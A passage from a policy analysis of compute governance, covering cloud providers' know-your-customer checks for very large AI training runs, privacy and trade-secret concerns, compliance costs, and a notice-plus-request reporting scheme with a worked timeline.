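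They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Negotiations over such large orders give the provider a chance to verify the customer before the run starts. *Governing Through the Cloud* would extend the checks to domestic developers, since the risks don't come only from foreigners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also require providers to refuse large amounts of compute to unverified customers.

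Regulators did little to enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim cite this history as a reason for regulators to impose meaningful penalties for deliberate violations from the start.

Privacy objections concern both what the government collects and what it might demand later. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify the information, how to keep it secure and whether collecting it would violate privacy or property rights. They cite the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a suspect's iPhone, and recommend that regulators collect only a few essential facts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an assessment that KYC checks on cloud customers conflict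 with other rules, including privacy law.

Chip-hours reveal much less than code or data, but they can still be a trade secret. A competitor that learns of a sudden order for 64,000 chips can infer that a developer is about to train a large model. This becomes a serious problem if providers share customers' figures to detect split runs, because some providers build competing models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that American competition law might restrict such sharing. They suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Reporting the figures to a government agency would also keep them from competitors, but the agency would have to protect them.

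Cost is a much weaker objection to a narrow scheme than to a rule that covers every cloud account. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but banks have to monitor millions of customers. A cloud provider would need to investigate only customers who rent enough chips for a very large run. Strict American checks could also drive customers to countries with looser rules, so Egan and Heim want other governments to adopt similar checks.

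### A short notice followed by requests

An authority could combine an automatic notice with a power to request more information, as the EU does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise recommends treating a threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny.

1. On 15 January the developer sends a short notice with its name, the planned number of operations, the start date and the location of the chips.
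2. The authority sends questions on 30 January about safety tests and protection against theft. With 30 days to reply, the developer answers by 1 March, the day the training starts.
3. Before handing over the chips, the provider asks for proof that the developer has filed the notice, a check that *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests.
4. During or after the run, the authority can ask the provider for its usage records and compare them with the developer's figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares such checks to selective tax audits.

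Asking a customer for proof of the notice is simpler for the provider than judging whether the customer is suspicious. It also protects trade secrets better than routine reports on every large customer, because the authority receives detailed information only about the runs it chooses to examine. The notice itself would still need protection, since the date and planned size it contains could help a competitor.

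If the developer uses three providers, its notice should name all of them, and the authority can add up their records. The duty to ask for proof should then depend on the number of chips a customer orders, because no single provider would run 10^26 operations. Each would supply about 21,000 H100s, which is still clearly a large order.

The two sets of figures will rarely match exactly. Egan and Heim write that a developer's total use can be two to four times the compute of the final training run, because the developer also runs experiments. A customer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations might therefore have trained a model with only 5 × 10^25. The authority would have to ask what the other operations were for, and the provider could confirm only part of the answer without seeing the customer's work.

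The combination is weakest when a developer owns its chips and files no notice, because no provider asks for proof or holds usage records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to verify them. To find an unreported run, the authority would need other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use or a tip from an employee.
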